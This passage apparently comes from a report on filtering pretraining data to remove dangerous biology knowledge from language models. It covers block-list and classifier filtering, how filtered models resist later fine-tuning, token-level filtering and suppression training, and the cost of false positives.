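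Their strict filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a block list. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents that the block list had caught in the final phase and restored those it considered harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the documents it reviewed.

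The filtered models had little knowledge of the targeted biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This may be partly because they repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total amount of training text the same. A false positive then removes a document's content from the training data without reducing the amount of training.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards only after pretraining. This matters most for open models, because their developers cannot impose a filter on copies that other people run. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplied in the prompt.

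When the harm is this severe, a high cost ratio can justify removing one document in twelve. The removal mainly hurts people who need knowledge close to the forbidden subject, such as medical researchers, and a test of unrelated abilities will not detect that loss. A more precise filter reduces it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, it made learning about medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. With enough training, the method also worked despite errors in the labels.

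False positives do more harm if a developer also uses the removed text to train the model against the subject, a technique called suppression. *DETER* (2026) tested this on models with up to about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. After filtering alone, the largest model needed further training on 0.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. After suppression, it needed about 2.1 million. If the filter wrongly selects a harmless document for suppression, the model misses what it could have learned from the document and is also trained to avoid its content. A developer could therefore use two thresholds on the same score, removing every document above the lower one but using only those above the higher one for suppression.
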